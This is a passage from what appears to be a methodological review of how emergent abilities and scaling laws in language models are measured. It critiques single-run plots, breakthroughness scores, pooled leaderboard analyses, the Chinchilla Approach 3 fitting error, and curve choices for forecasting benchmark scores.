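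Wu and Lo suggest that as models get larger, they at first fall for traps in the hard questions. One question asks how heat does not flow according to the second law of thermodynamics. On average, the smaller models gave a probability of 29% to an answer that would be correct without the word "not" and 18% to the right answer. For the easy questions, Wu and Lo point to double descent, a known pattern in which larger networks first overfit their training data and then improve again.

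However, they used the same small models to decide which questions were easy and to draw the trends, which can create the pattern even if none of those models can answer the questions. Suppose the smallest and largest models below the threshold give every option 25%, while the medium-sized ones give option A 40% and the others 20% each, whatever the question. Questions whose answer is A will then count as easy and the rest as hard. As model size increases, the correct option's share rises from 25% to 40% and returns to 25% on the easy questions, and falls from 25% to 20% and returns to 25% on the hard ones. The average over all questions stays at 25% if a quarter of the answers are A.

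One of the "easy" MMLU questions gives some reason to suspect such habits. Few people would call it easy, since it asks how many Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935, and the small models' average probabilities fall from A to D (44%, 30%, 17% and 9%). Wu and Lo did not find the pattern on three tests where performance does not rise suddenly. This does not rule out the alternative explanation, because small models already do better than guessing on those tests, so habits matter less there. A better check would sort the questions using some model families and draw the trends for others that do not share their habits.

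The pattern also depends on the metric. Accuracy on the hardest groups of questions falls to almost zero and shows no clear recovery before the threshold. When performance is measured by the correct option's original probability instead of its share, it never worsens with scale on two of the three main tests. Wu and Lo explain that small models give every option of a hard question a probability near zero, so guessing and favouring a tempting wrong option score about the same on this metric.

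Wu and Lo also used the separate trends to forecast the rise. Using only models below the threshold, they fitted one polynomial to the easy questions and another to the hard ones, averaged the two and converted the result into accuracy. On MMLU, this predicted a sharp rise that an S-shaped curve fitted to overall accuracy did not predict. But they had found the threshold by looking at the larger models' scores, and they chose polynomials of degree 5 and 2 to match the shapes they had observed. With degree 7 for the easy questions, or 4 or 6 for the hard ones, the forecasts were poor. A forecaster who didn't already know about the rise would have had little reason to choose the degrees that worked.

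### One training run per size

Plotting only one training run per model size, with no averaging over runs, can also create a jump. Zhao and colleagues used 250 random seeds per size for counting and 200 for addition, and their runs fell into a successful cluster and a failed one. They tested the networks on problems longer than any in training, such as 40-digit additions after training on additions with up to 35 digits.

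Suppose that a successful run scores 90% and a failed one 5%, and that the probability of success rises steadily with model size.

| Model size | Probability of success | Mean over many runs | Most common result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 2 | 30% | 30.5% | 5% |
| 3 | 50% | 47.5% | 5% or 90% |
| 4 | 70% | 64.5% | 90% |
| 5 | 90% | 81.5% | 90% |

The mean rises by 17 points at every step. But someone who trains one model per size will see only scores of 5% and 90%, so every rise on the plot is a jump of 85 points. If the runs are independent, 57% of such plots show one jump and no falls, and another 41% show at least one fall from 90% to 5%. In the plots with one jump and no falls, the jump usually comes after the second or third size, and otherwise after the first or fourth. Two laboratories could therefore report different "critical sizes" for the same ability without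 either making a mistake.

In the addition experiments, the most common score jumped at a certain network size, while the share of runs above 20% accuracy and the average score of those runs mostly rose gradually. Berti and colleagues cite such two-peaked outcomes as part of the evidence that some abrupt changes remain when researchers use continuous metrics.

Zhao and colleagues tested this with a continuous error score. They took the highest loss on any single token in each answer and averaged these values over all answers. This score has no threshold that could split similar runs into two groups, but the runs still formed clusters. They did not use the average loss per token because it would have hidden the failures. A network with a loss of 0.01 on each of 39 digits and 4 on the last one will almost never write the whole answer correctly, but its average loss is only 0.11.

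A mean over runs can also be a score that no run came close to. In another experiment, networks had to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" Networks with three layers clustered around 70% accuracy. Most of those with six layers reached 100%, but some consistently applied a wrong rule and scored 0%. If seven in ten of the six-layer networks had reached 100% and the rest had scored 0%, their mean would also have been 70%, although none of them would have scored near that.

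The clusters also appeared in the Qwen2.5 language models that Zhao and colleagues had partly retrained. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the new training data, some of the 80 runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 25% or more. Others scored close to 0 because they did not answer in the required format. All runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around or above chance. (The main text gives 80 runs for the larger model, but the appendix gives 20.) For the smaller model, the loss on MMLU also formed clusters, while the loss on ordinary training text had a single smooth peak. These runs started from the same pretrained models, so they probably understate how much complete training runs differ, and they cannot show whether runs of much larger models would form clusters.

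Separating the probability of success from the quality of successful runs can also explain why performance sometimes worsens with size. On the counting task, average accuracy fell and then rose as the networks became wider. Successful runs improved steadily with width, and the fall came entirely from a lower probability of success.

In the addition experiments, the cluster of successful runs appeared abruptly when networks reached three layers, or a width of two attention heads (parallel units within a layer). Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task, well below the size at which most runs succeed. They could not test for a more gradual transition at intermediate sizes, because layers and heads come only in whole numbers.

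Estimating a probability of success takes many training runs. Even 80 runs leave a margin of error of about 11 points either way when the true probability is 50%. With five runs per model size, the margin would be more than 40 points, and a developer who trains a single frontier model cannot estimate the probability from that one run.

### Averaging the last checkpoints

Averaging checkpoints (snapshots saved during training) takes much less compute because it requires no additional runs. Scores fluctuate even late in training. Heineman and colleagues saw a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge vary within a range of 1.7 points over its last 30 checkpoints, so the score from a single final checkpoint might fall at either end of that range.

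One study tested whether averaging the final checkpoints of small models improves forecasts of a 13-billion-parameter model's score, defined as the loss on the correct answer divided by the answer's length in bytes. With averaging, the forecast error fell on 20 of 30 tasks. Some of the falls were large, such as from 7.5% to 3.9% of the true value on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but on HumanEval the error rose from 7.7% to 8.9%. For the average of all tasks, it fell from 1.03% to 0.86%. If averaging made no difference and the tasks were independent, the error would still fall on 20 or more of the 30 tasks about 5% of the time, so this is moderate evidence for a small benefit.

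Averaging also helped slightly with choosing training data. Heineman and colleagues ranked 25 datasets by the scores of models with 60 million parameters and checked how many pairs of datasets had the same order at a billion parameters. Averaging the checkpoints of both the small and the large models raised the agreement from 68.9% to 71.3% for the average of all tasks, but lowered it by up to one percentage point on at least five individual tasks.

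Twenty additional training runs showed that benchmarks whose scores fluctuate a lot between checkpoints also tend to vary a lot between random seeds. An analyst can therefore use checkpoints to identify noisy benchmarks without training more models. But averaging the checkpoints of one run does not average out differences between runs. If a run falls in a cluster of failed runs like those Zhao and colleagues found, averaging its last 30 checkpoints only measures that run's failed performance more precisely.

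Averaging also makes the score too low if the model is still improving. If the score rises by 0.2 points per checkpoint, the mean of the last 30 checkpoints is 2.9 points below the final score. And if an ability appears during training, as the ability to answer MMLU questions with letters did in the OLMo model, averaging checkpoints from before and after it appears makes the change look gradual, as a moving average over model sizes does.

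### When smoothing is justified

An average is safe to use when the differences it removes do not matter for the question. In a comparison of model sizes, it does not matter which of the last few checkpoints happened to do best, so averaging them is reasonable once the score has levelled off. The mean over training runs is useful for choosing between two training methods, but a developer will release one particular model, and that model's safety depends on how its own run turned out. An average over tasks can show how fast models are improving in general, but it is unreliable for detecting any single dangerous ability.

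A plot with a smoothed line should also show the original points, and its caption should state how many points are in each average and whether that average includes later models. A plot of the running best should also show the models below the line, because the number of them affects how high the line is. A plot of an average over tasks should include the curve for each task, or at least give the largest rise on any one task.

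Plotting each repeated training run as a dot is better than drawing an error bar. If 10 runs score 5% and 10 score 90%, the mean is 47.5% with a standard error of about 10 points, and a reader would conclude that the model solves roughly half of the problems.

Analysts can also test a smoothing method on simulated scores before relying on it. They can create one set of scores with a jump and another with a steady rise, each with as many models and as much noise as the real data, and smooth both. If the two smoothed curves look alike, as they do with a three-point average over six models, the smoothed plot of the real data cannot show whether there was a jump.

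## Counting jumps across a whole benchmark

To learn how common emergent abilities are, and whether they appear only under certain metrics, researchers have to search hundreds of scaling curves rather than rely on examples of single jumps. They have used formulas to pick out the curves that contain a jump.

### Linearity and breakthroughness

Srivastava and colleagues (2022) defined two such formulas in *Beyond the Imitation Game*, the paper that introduced BIG-bench. Both use a model family's scores on one task, in order of model size, and the steps between neighbouring scores:

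linearity = R / √(mean of the squared steps)

breakthroughness = R / √(median of the squared steps)

R is the highest score minus the lowest, made negative if the highest score comes from a smaller model than the lowest score does. One large step raises the mean of the squared steps but hardly changes their median, so a jump lowers linearity and raises breakthroughness.

Suppose five models score 0, 0, 0, 0.01 and 0.6. The steps are 0, 0, 0.01 and 0.59, and their squares are 0, 0, 0.0001 and 0.3481. The median of the squares is the average of the middle two, 0.00005, so breakthroughness is 0.6/√0.00005, or about 85. Linearity is about 2. If the scores instead rise steadily from 0 to 0.6, every step is 0.15 and both measures equal 4.

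Linearity cannot exceed the number of steps, but breakthroughness has no upper limit because its denominator is zero when more than half of the steps are zero.

| Scores in order of size | Linearity | Breakthroughness |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.01, 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0, 0, 0.01, 0.6 | 1.8 | 60 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0.01, 0.6 | 2.0 | 85 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.01, 0.6 | 2.3 | infinite |
| 0, 0.15, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
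| 0, 0.59, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 2.0 | 85 |

The first four rows contain the same climb from 0 to 0.01 to 0.6 and differ only in how many smaller models failed. Adding a few tiny models that fail completely raises breakthroughness from 1.4 to infinity. In the last row, the second-smallest model can already do the task and the larger ones add almost nothing, yet breakthroughness is the same as in the worked example. Breakthroughness ignores the order of the steps, so a high value does not show that the ability was missing until some large size.

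The formulas also ignore how far apart the model sizes are. If a score rises by 20 percentage points with every tenfold increase in size, five evenly spaced models give a breakthroughness of 4. If the second, third and fourth models are each twice as large as the one before, and the fifth is 100 times as large as the fourth, the same trend gives 9.6.

Noise has the opposite effect, and it affects some metrics more than others. Small models that fail an exact-match task all score exactly 0, so the steps between them are zero. Small models that guess on a multiple-choice task get slightly different scores. Scores of 0.24, 0.27, 0.23, 0.26 and 0.80 give a breakthroughness of only 16, although the last model leads the others by nearly as much as in the worked example. A search for high values will therefore find jumps more easily on exact-match tasks.

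### The survey of BIG-bench metrics

In their 2023 paper, Schaeffer and colleagues calculated breakthroughness, which they call the emergence score, for combinations of a task, a metric and a model family. BIG-bench tasks have 39 preferred metrics in total, and at most 5 of these showed a possible emergent ability on any task for any family.

A high emergence score only suggests an emergent ability, so Schaeffer and colleagues also used a list of cases that Jason Wei had labelled by hand. The list involved 4 of the 39 metrics, and more than 92% of the cases fell under multiple-choice accuracy or exact match, the two metrics whose steepness the paper explains mathematically. They concluded that emergent abilities appear under particular metrics and are not a property of particular tasks and model families.

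The count of 5 depends on the cut-off for a high score. Berti and colleagues give a cut-off of 100, which they consider too strict. They point out that four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get an emergence score of only 8.5, although most readers would see a jump. They suggest that scores between 20 and 100 might also count as emergent, but this would still exclude their own example. No single cut-off can work well for families with different numbers of models. They also quote results for GPT-3 on three-digit addition, where the three largest models scored about 1%, 8% and 80%. This is one of the best-known jumps in the field, but those three results alone give an emergence score of 1.5.

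Whether a case passes can even depend on how the median is calculated. Berti and colleagues describe the cut-off as a range 100 times the median difference between neighbouring scores. In the worked example, the median difference is 0.005 and the range is 120 times as large, so the example would pass. But the published formula takes the median after squaring and gives 85, which is below the cut-off.

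### How common the two metrics are

The 92% figure means little unless we know what share of all combinations use those two metrics. If that share were also 92%, labelled jumps would be just as frequent under the other metrics. The table shows how the conclusion changes with this share.

| Share of all combinations scored by the two metrics | How much more frequent jumps are under them than under the others |
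|---|---|
| 50% | 11.5 times |
| 80% | 2.9 times |
| 90% | 1.3 times |
| 95% | 0.6 times (less frequent) |

Neither the preprint nor the conference version reports the share, so the figure could be strong evidence for the paper's explanation or none at all. A high share is plausible because multiple-choice questions and short answers with one correct form are the easiest tasks to score automatically.

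The figure of 5 out of 39 has the same problem. Some of the 39 metrics have names such as "gender_minority_stereotype_score" and "targets_reached", which suggest that they were designed for one or a few related tasks. A metric used on a single task has far fewer chances to show a jump than one used on a hundred. The list also includes "accuracy", "avg_acc", "mean_accuracy" and "pair-wise-accuracy", which sound about as strict as multiple-choice accuracy. The paper names exact match, multiple-choice accuracy and ROUGE-L-Sum, a measure of how much a text overlaps with reference texts, among the five metrics that showed possible emergence. At most two of the four accuracy metrics can be among the five, so at least two showed no jumps. If strictness caused the jumps, those metrics probably showed none because few tasks used them.

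Schaeffer and colleagues argue that because BIG-bench often scores a task under several metrics, the lack of jumps under the other metrics suggests that jumps disappear when the scoring changes. This would be a good argument if it compared metrics on the same tasks, but a count across the whole benchmark mixes the effect of the metric with the effect of the task, because task designers choose metrics to suit the task. Exact match suits arithmetic, for example, so if arithmetic abilities really did appear suddenly, many of the jumps would occur under exact match even if the metric did not cause them.

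A better survey would take every task with both a strict and a lenient metric and count four outcomes: a jump under both, under neither, under only the strict metric, or under only the lenient one. Their explanation predicts many jumps under only the strict metric and few under both. The LaMDA comparison described earlier is a small version of this test, limited to tasks with a jump under the strict metric. According to Berti and colleagues, changing the metric removed signs of emergence on only three tasks, because another, on Swahili and English proverbs, showed no jump under the original metric either.

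### Jumps that arise by luck

Schaeffer and colleagues also raise the problem of multiple comparisons. Anyone who looks at enough curves will find some that jump by chance. They estimate that BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, and put the total at around a million combinations.

But 220 × 40 × 10 is 88,000, about one eleventh of that figure. The mistake appears in both the preprint and the conference version. Even the corrected number is probably much too high, because the survey found about 40 preferred metrics across the whole benchmark, and not all of them apply to every task. A task about chemical elements, for example, has no gender-bias score. With one preferred metric per task, there would be 2,200 combinations.

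If one flat curve in 10,000 looked like a jump by luck, a million combinations would contain about 100 false jumps, 88,000 would contain about 9, and 2,200 would probably contain none. The combinations are not independent, because the same lucky answers can raise a model's score under several metrics at once and different families answer the same questions. This does not change the average number of false jumps, but it makes them cluster, so the chance of finding none is usually higher than if the combinations were independent.

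A model that guesses on 100 four-option questions will score 25 on average, but it can score higher by luck. An analyst who tests one such model and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm would count a score of 33 or more as better than guessing. An analyst who searches many combinations of model and task can keep the total risk of a false alarm at 5% by testing each one at 5% divided by the number of combinations. This is the Bonferroni correction, which remains valid when the combinations are dependent, though it is then stricter than necessary.

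| Combinations searched | Lowest score that counts as more than luck |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33 |
| 2,200 | 45 |
| 88,000 | 49 |
| 1,000,000 | 51 |

The mistake in the multiplication moves the required score by only 2 points, so it makes little practical difference. Searching many combinations can easily produce a false jump from 25% to 40%, because a guesser scores 40% or more about 7 times in 10,000. But lucky guessing cannot plausibly explain a rise to 60%, even after a million attempts. Shorter tests are much more vulnerable, since a guesser scores 50% or more on 20 questions about once in 70 attempts.

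The usual remedy is to test the selected cases again with new questions. The arithmetic jumps appeared again under exact match in the new GPT-3 answers that Schaeffer and colleagues collected, so the jumps were not lucky results from a large search. But new questions do not rule out luck in training, because they test the same trained models. A search across ten families could still pick out one whose smaller model happened to train badly.

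### A reanalysis of thousands of leaderboard models

Another approach is to pool models from many developers and estimate one curve for each benchmark. Sun, Wang and Søgaard (2024) did this in *Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs*, using 1,186 models from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. In a longer analysis in *Neurocomputing*, which Berti and colleagues summarise, Sun and Wang (2025) added a second snapshot with 4,569 models and six harder benchmarks. This snapshot covers nearly all of the leaderboard's second version, which held results for 4,576 models when it closed, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

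Both analyses use generalised additive mixed models, a kind of statistical model that fits a flexible curve and allows for differences between groups. For the first snapshot, the equation for each benchmark was

ln(score) = constant + s(ln N) + shift for the architecture + error

N is the number of parameters, and s is a smooth curve that the method estimates from the data. The shift is a random effect. Each architecture, such as Llama or GPT-2, can lie above or below the common curve, and the method assumes these shifts come from a normal distribution. This prevents one strong architecture from bending the curve only because many of its models have the same size.

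Model size had a statistically significant effect on all twelve benchmarks. According to Berti and colleagues, none of the curves had the typical shape of an emergent ability, a long flat stretch near chance followed by a sharp rise. The curves were continuous, and many were wavy or U-shaped. Gains became unpredictable above about 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and about 84 billion on the harder ones. On three of the harder benchmarks, scores declined beyond that size. Sun and Wang call this pattern "gradual emergent abilities".

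The 2024 preprint is less clear about the flat stretch. Sun and colleagues write that none of their six curves has one, but they also report that MMLU, a benchmark on which researchers had reported emergence, did not improve until about 1.3 billion parameters. The curve for TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, fell, then rose, and ended lower than it started.

They describe the curve for GSM8K as largely linear. But both axes are logarithmic, so three models, each ten times as large as the last, would also fall on a straight line if they scored 0.5%, 5% and 50%.

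### What pooling can hide

The method tends to produce gradual curves because it penalises sharp bends to avoid fitting noise. If the data contained a break, the fitted curve would show it as a slope. A smooth curve is therefore weak evidence that there was no break, unless the analyst also shows that a curve with a step fits no better.

Pooling different families can hide jumps even without this penalty, just as averaging over tasks can. If each family jumps at a different model size, the average over the families rises gradually. The shifts for architecture do not fix this, because they move a family's whole curve up or down without changing the model size at which it jumps.

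Pooling model families can also create an apparent decline. On the leaderboard's version of ARC-Challenge, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scored slightly higher than the older Llama 2 with 13 billion. A plot of score against model size therefore drops between these two models, although both families improve with size. The number of parameters is a poor measure of scale when models come from different years and differ greatly in training data. This may explain some of the declines and waves among the largest models, which Sun and Wang interpret as unpredictability.

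The large number of models also makes the evidence seem more extensive than it is. In the first snapshot, 54% of the models were based on Llama, whose developers released only a handful of sizes. Many of the leaderboard's models are fine-tuned versions of the same base models, so their scores are not independent measurements of the effect of size. About a fifth of the models had between 6.53 and 6.65 billion parameters, and comparing them reveals almost nothing about how scores change with size. Another fifth was spread between about 13 and 180 billion, the range in which GPT-3's addition score jumped. Sun and colleagues rescaled the scores to reduce the influence of common architectures and got similar curves, but rescaling does not add model sizes or independent training runs.

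One result suggests that the data are too mixed to show even a well-established trend. Sun and colleagues fitted a separate curve to models that had only been pretrained and found hardly any effect of size on MMLU, but Wu and Lo found that MMLU accuracy rose with training compute among the largest of their 56 models. An analysis that does not detect this rise could easily fail to detect a jump.

The benchmarks are also coarser than the tasks on which researchers have reported jumps. The second snapshot includes BIG-bench Hard, a collection of 23 BIG-bench tasks that all use multiple-choice or exact-match grading, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes. These two metrics dominate Wei's list, yet the combined curve has no sharp rise. The individual tasks may improve gradually, or they may jump at different model sizes and the average hides the jumps.

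An analyst could test for jumps more directly by keeping only the leaderboard's base models, fitting each task separately, and giving each family its own curve, with and without a step. However, few families on the leaderboard have more than a handful of sizes, so most of these fits could not distinguish a step from a steep slope. The data are better suited to forecasting the scores of models left out of the fit, and other researchers have used the leaderboard for this.

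## Refitting published curves and testing their forecasts

A forecast depends on the curve that an analyst fits, and the fit can go wrong even when every measurement is sound. The best-documented case is the scaling law behind DeepMind's Chinchilla. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models to find out how a developer should divide a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more training text. They estimated the answer in three ways. In Approach 1, they trained models of fixed sizes on varying amounts of data. In Approach 2, they compared models of different sizes that had used the same compute. In Approach 3, they fitted the loss formula given earlier to their runs:

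L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The first two approaches gave an optimum of about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla (1.4 trillion tokens for 70 billion parameters). The published formula from Approach 3 implied about 70. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a reanalysis by the research organisation Epoch AI, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues traced the disagreement to mistakes in fitting that formula.

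### Recovering the data from a figure

DeepMind had not published the individual runs as a table, so Besiroglu and colleagues read them from a figure. It shows each run as a coloured dot, with training compute on the horizontal axis, model size on the vertical axis and the final loss as the colour. Because the figure is a vector graphic, the PDF stores the position and colour of every dot as numbers. The team extracted these numbers and used the axis labels to convert positions into FLOPs and parameters. They then calculated the number of training tokens from C ≈ 6ND.

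Colour gave the least precise measurements. The scale has 256 shades for losses between 2 and 5, so neighbouring shades represent losses about 0.4% apart, and the team could recover each loss only to within about 0.01. They recovered data for 245 runs and excluded five in which the models had seen fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter and had unusually high losses.

The vertical axis had no tick marks, which led to a dispute over the model sizes. Shape of Code's *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a blog post, repeated the extraction from the original PDF and got sizes that differed by about 10%. Its author had assumed that a dashed line next to the label "40B" marked exactly 40 billion parameters. After an exchange with Besiroglu and a check against a second plot, he concluded that the line lies at 39.554 billion. This 1% error mattered because he had calibrated the whole axis from that line and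 the one at 100 billion. The axis is logarithmic, so the error grows with distance from those lines, reaching about 9% at 100 million parameters. With the corrected value, his scale matches the one Besiroglu and colleagues used.

### What went wrong in the fit

Hoffmann and colleagues chose the five constants in the formula by minimising the Huber loss, a penalty that treats small and large errors differently. If r is the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and the actual loss, the penalty for one run is

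r²/2 if |r| ≤ δ, and δ(|r| − δ/2) otherwise

with δ = 0.001. Large errors count in proportion to their size instead of its square, which keeps a few odd runs from dominating the result.

An optimiser is an algorithm that adjusts the constants step by step to reduce the penalty, and it stops when further progress falls below a fixed tolerance. Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the penalties over their runs when they should have added them up. Averaging does not change which constants are best, but with 400 runs it makes the penalty and any improvement in it 400 times smaller. The penalties were already small, at only about 0.00001 for a run whose loss is 1% off the curve, so the improvements soon fell below the tolerance and the optimiser stopped before it reached the best values. Sebastian Borgeaud, one of the paper's lead authors, confirmed this explanation after the first version of the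 reanalysis appeared.

Rounding made the published formula fit the data worse. The paper gives β as 0.28, but Besiroglu and colleagues found the value 0.2849 in a comment in its source file. For a typical dataset of 10¹¹ tokens, the rounding makes the term B/D^β about 13% too large. On the recovered data, the log likelihood (higher means a better fit) was 562 for the rounded constants, 838 for the unrounded ones and 880 for the new fit.

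| | Original, as printed | Original, unrounded | Refit (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2085.43 (1293.23) |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |
| Best tokens per parameter at 10²¹ FLOPs | 50 | 34 | 22 |
| At Chinchilla's budget, 5.9 × 10²³ FLOPs | 93 | 59 | 18 |
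| At 10²⁶ FLOPs | 153 | 93 | 16 |

The last three rows come from minimising the formula for a fixed budget C = 6ND, which gives

D/N = (βB/(αA))^(2/(α + β)) × (C/6)^((α − β)/(α + β))

The recommended ratio depends on compute unless α and β are equal, so the figures of 70 and 20 that Besiroglu and colleagues give are approximate. In the original fit, α is larger than β, so the ratio rises with compute. In the refit, they are nearly equal, so the ratio hardly changes.

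The unrounded original fit and the refit give nearly the same predictions in the middle of the data. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, both predict a loss of 2.53. For Chinchilla, which is larger than any of the models in the fit, the original predicts 1.92 and the refit predicts 1.97. Their estimates of the best amount of data per parameter at Chinchilla's budget also differ by a factor of three. A plot of the fitted curve against the runs would have shown little sign of either difference.

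### The narrow intervals

Hoffmann and colleagues also reported how the best model size grows with compute. According to the formula, it grows as C^a, where

a = β/(α + β)

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for a, the exponent that describes how the best model size grows with compute. The interval came from a bootstrap, which draws many random samples of the training runs, with repeats allowed, and refits the formula to each sample to see how much the estimate varies. The optimiser stopped early on every sample, so the constants stayed close to their starting values and the estimates of a hardly varied.

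When Besiroglu and colleagues let the optimiser run to the end, they got a = 0.513 and an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, 50 times the published width. Interval width shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so matching the published width would have required about 2,500 times as many runs, or 600,000.

Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, tested whether errors in reading the colours had widened the new interval. They used another figure from the Chinchilla paper, which shows loss on an axis and can be read to three or four significant digits. They recovered 115 runs and got an interval 0.045 wide around a value of about 0.50. They also reproduced the narrow interval by starting each refit from the constants that fitted the full data.

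The correction did not change Chinchilla's practical advice, since the refit agrees with Approaches 1 and 2, but it showed that the advice is much less certain than it had seemed. At 10²⁶ FLOPs and above, the refit is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. Including the five excluded runs changes the best ratio to 25.6 tokens per parameter and raises the standard error of B to about 62,000, five times the estimate of B.

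People who had used the formula for other purposes were most affected. On Epoch AI's website, Besiroglu and colleagues list work on the cost of running models, carbon footprints and whether developers will run out of training text, along with several of Epoch AI's own studies. Such work needs to predict the loss of models that are not compute-optimal, and only the formula from Approach 3 does this.

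### Other choices behind the same law

The parameter counts of the Chinchilla models are also ambiguous. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) recalculated them from the dimensions of each network and got values that differed from the published ones by 4 to 15%. The best ratio of training tokens to parameters stayed near 20 whichever counts they used. If every count is off by the same factor, a different value of the coefficient A compensates and the exponents stay the same. A constant error does change the exponent α, because it alters small models proportionally more than large ones. When the team subtracted or added up to 40 million parameters, nearly the size of the smallest model, α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48.

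Errors of this kind help to explain why Chinchilla's law contradicted an earlier one by Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in which the best model size grows as C^0.88. Under that law, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 7.6 times as large on only 1.3 times as much data, while an exponent of 0.5 means 3.2 times as much of both. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) analysed over 900 training runs, first imitating Kaplan's methods and then changing them one at a time. On one of their two datasets, the exponent started at 0.84. It fell to 0.71 when they counted the compute of the network's last layer, which is a large share of the total in small models, and then to 0.60 when they shortened the warmup, the opening phase in which the learning rate (the training speed) gradually increases, which had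 lasted too long for small models. Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed the way Kaplan's team lowered the learning rate towards the end of training, but correcting this only moved the exponent to 0.57. Returning to a constant rate after warmup and tuning the optimiser settings for each model size gave 0.50. Recounting compute requires only a new analysis, but finding the effects of warmup and tuning required training more models.

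In Approach 2, the analyst plots loss against the logarithm of model size for each compute budget, fits a parabola and takes its lowest point as the best size. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, show that this gives slightly wrong answers even on data without noise, because the true curve is lopsided unless α and β are equal. The error multiplies every optimum by the same factor, so it shifts the level of the fitted scaling law without changing the exponent. With data generated from Chinchilla's printed formula, the method recommended about 5% too few tokens at every budget.

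The errors can be larger on real data. Czech and colleagues extracted data on the runs behind Meta's Llama 3 from a figure and extrapolated to the compute budget of its largest version. Fitting parabolas gave a recommended token count about 60% higher than fitting the loss formula directly, which would waste 6.5% of the compute if the direct fit is right. The curve's lopsidedness explains little of this, since it led to only 0.2% waste in a simulation with similar exponents. The two methods nearly agreed once the team removed budgets at which the tested model sizes were poorly centred on the optimum or the curve was too flat to show a clear minimum.

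In *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of scaling laws, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) point out that the equation, the training setup and the optimisation method can each change a study's conclusions. The analysts in the Chinchilla case at least agreed on the equation, whereas analysts of benchmark scores do not agree on which one to fit.

### Choosing a curve for benchmark scores

The table shows three formulas that analysts have fitted to accuracy Q as a function of training compute C.

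| Curve | Formula | Adjustable numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Power law in log accuracy | −ln Q = A/C^α | 2 |
| Sigmoid | Q = y₀ + H/(1 + exp(−(s + t × log₁₀ C))) | 4 |
| Broken power law, one break | Q = a + b × C^(−c₀) × (1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f) | 6 |

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* uses the first formula, which has the same shape as the exact-match curve derived earlier. An ordinary power law in accuracy can only flatten out, so it cannot fit the benchmarks where accuracy first improves at an increasing rate. Zhang and colleagues fit leaderboard scores with the sigmoid, which rises from a floor y₀ to a ceiling y₀ + H.

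Caballero and colleagues (2023) proposed the broken power law for many kinds of metric. When C is far below the break d, the large bracket is close to 1, and Q − a follows a power law with exponent −c₀. Far above d, the exponent is −(c₀ + c₁). The number f determines how gradual the change is. The curve is smooth everywhere, but it can turn very sharply when f is small.

Because of this flexibility, the formula describes jumps well but predicts them poorly. The table below gives invented scores calculated from the formula with a = 0, b = 0.02, c₀ = 0, c₁ = −1 and f = 0.1. The columns differ only in the position of the break.

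| Compute (arbitrary units) | Break at 300 | Break at 3,000 | No break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 6.7% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10,000 | 67% | 6.7% | 2.0% |

At 100 units, the first curve is only a few millionths of a percentage point above the third, a difference too small for any benchmark to measure. An analyst with only the first three scores can't tell whether the final score will be 2% or 67%. Someone who fits the formula after seeing all five scores in the first column will find a break at about 300 and a nearly perfect match. That match is not evidence that anyone could have predicted the rise, especially since a formula with six adjustable numbers can fit almost any five points.

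A more gradual break is easier to detect in advance. With f = 1 and the break at 300, the score at 100 units is already 2.7%, and the final score is still about 69%. A test with a couple of thousand questions could distinguish 2.7% from 2%.

The sigmoid has a similar problem with its ceiling. Sigmoids that level off at 30% and 90% can both give scores of about 0.03%, 0.2% and 1.6% for three small models, each with ten times the compute of the last. At a hundred times the compute of the largest of these models, the first curve reaches 23% and the second 45%. The first formula in the table avoids this problem by fixing the ceiling at 100%. But if the real ceiling is lower, for example because some questions have wrong answer keys, its forecasts will eventually be too high.

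### Tests on held-out scores

Testing whether a curve predicts anything requires fitting it to some of the scores and comparing its predictions with the rest. The tests below differ in which scores they hold out.

| Test | Data | Held out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Revisiting the Scaling Properties*, fixed ratio | One training recipe with 20 tokens per parameter; 12 benchmarks | Runs with up to 6.7 times more compute | Average error of 2.0 points (power law) or 2.5 (broken power law) |
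| The same paper, several ratios | Five ratios of tokens to parameters | The largest runs and all runs with 160 tokens per parameter | Average error of 1.8 points |
| *Forecasting Downstream Performance*, ranking | 18 models from six families; 6 benchmarks | Two benchmarks at a time | Rank correlation of up to 0.81 |
| The same paper, training runs | Early snapshots of a run | Later snapshots, over an 18-fold range of compute | About half the error of forecasts from loss or compute |
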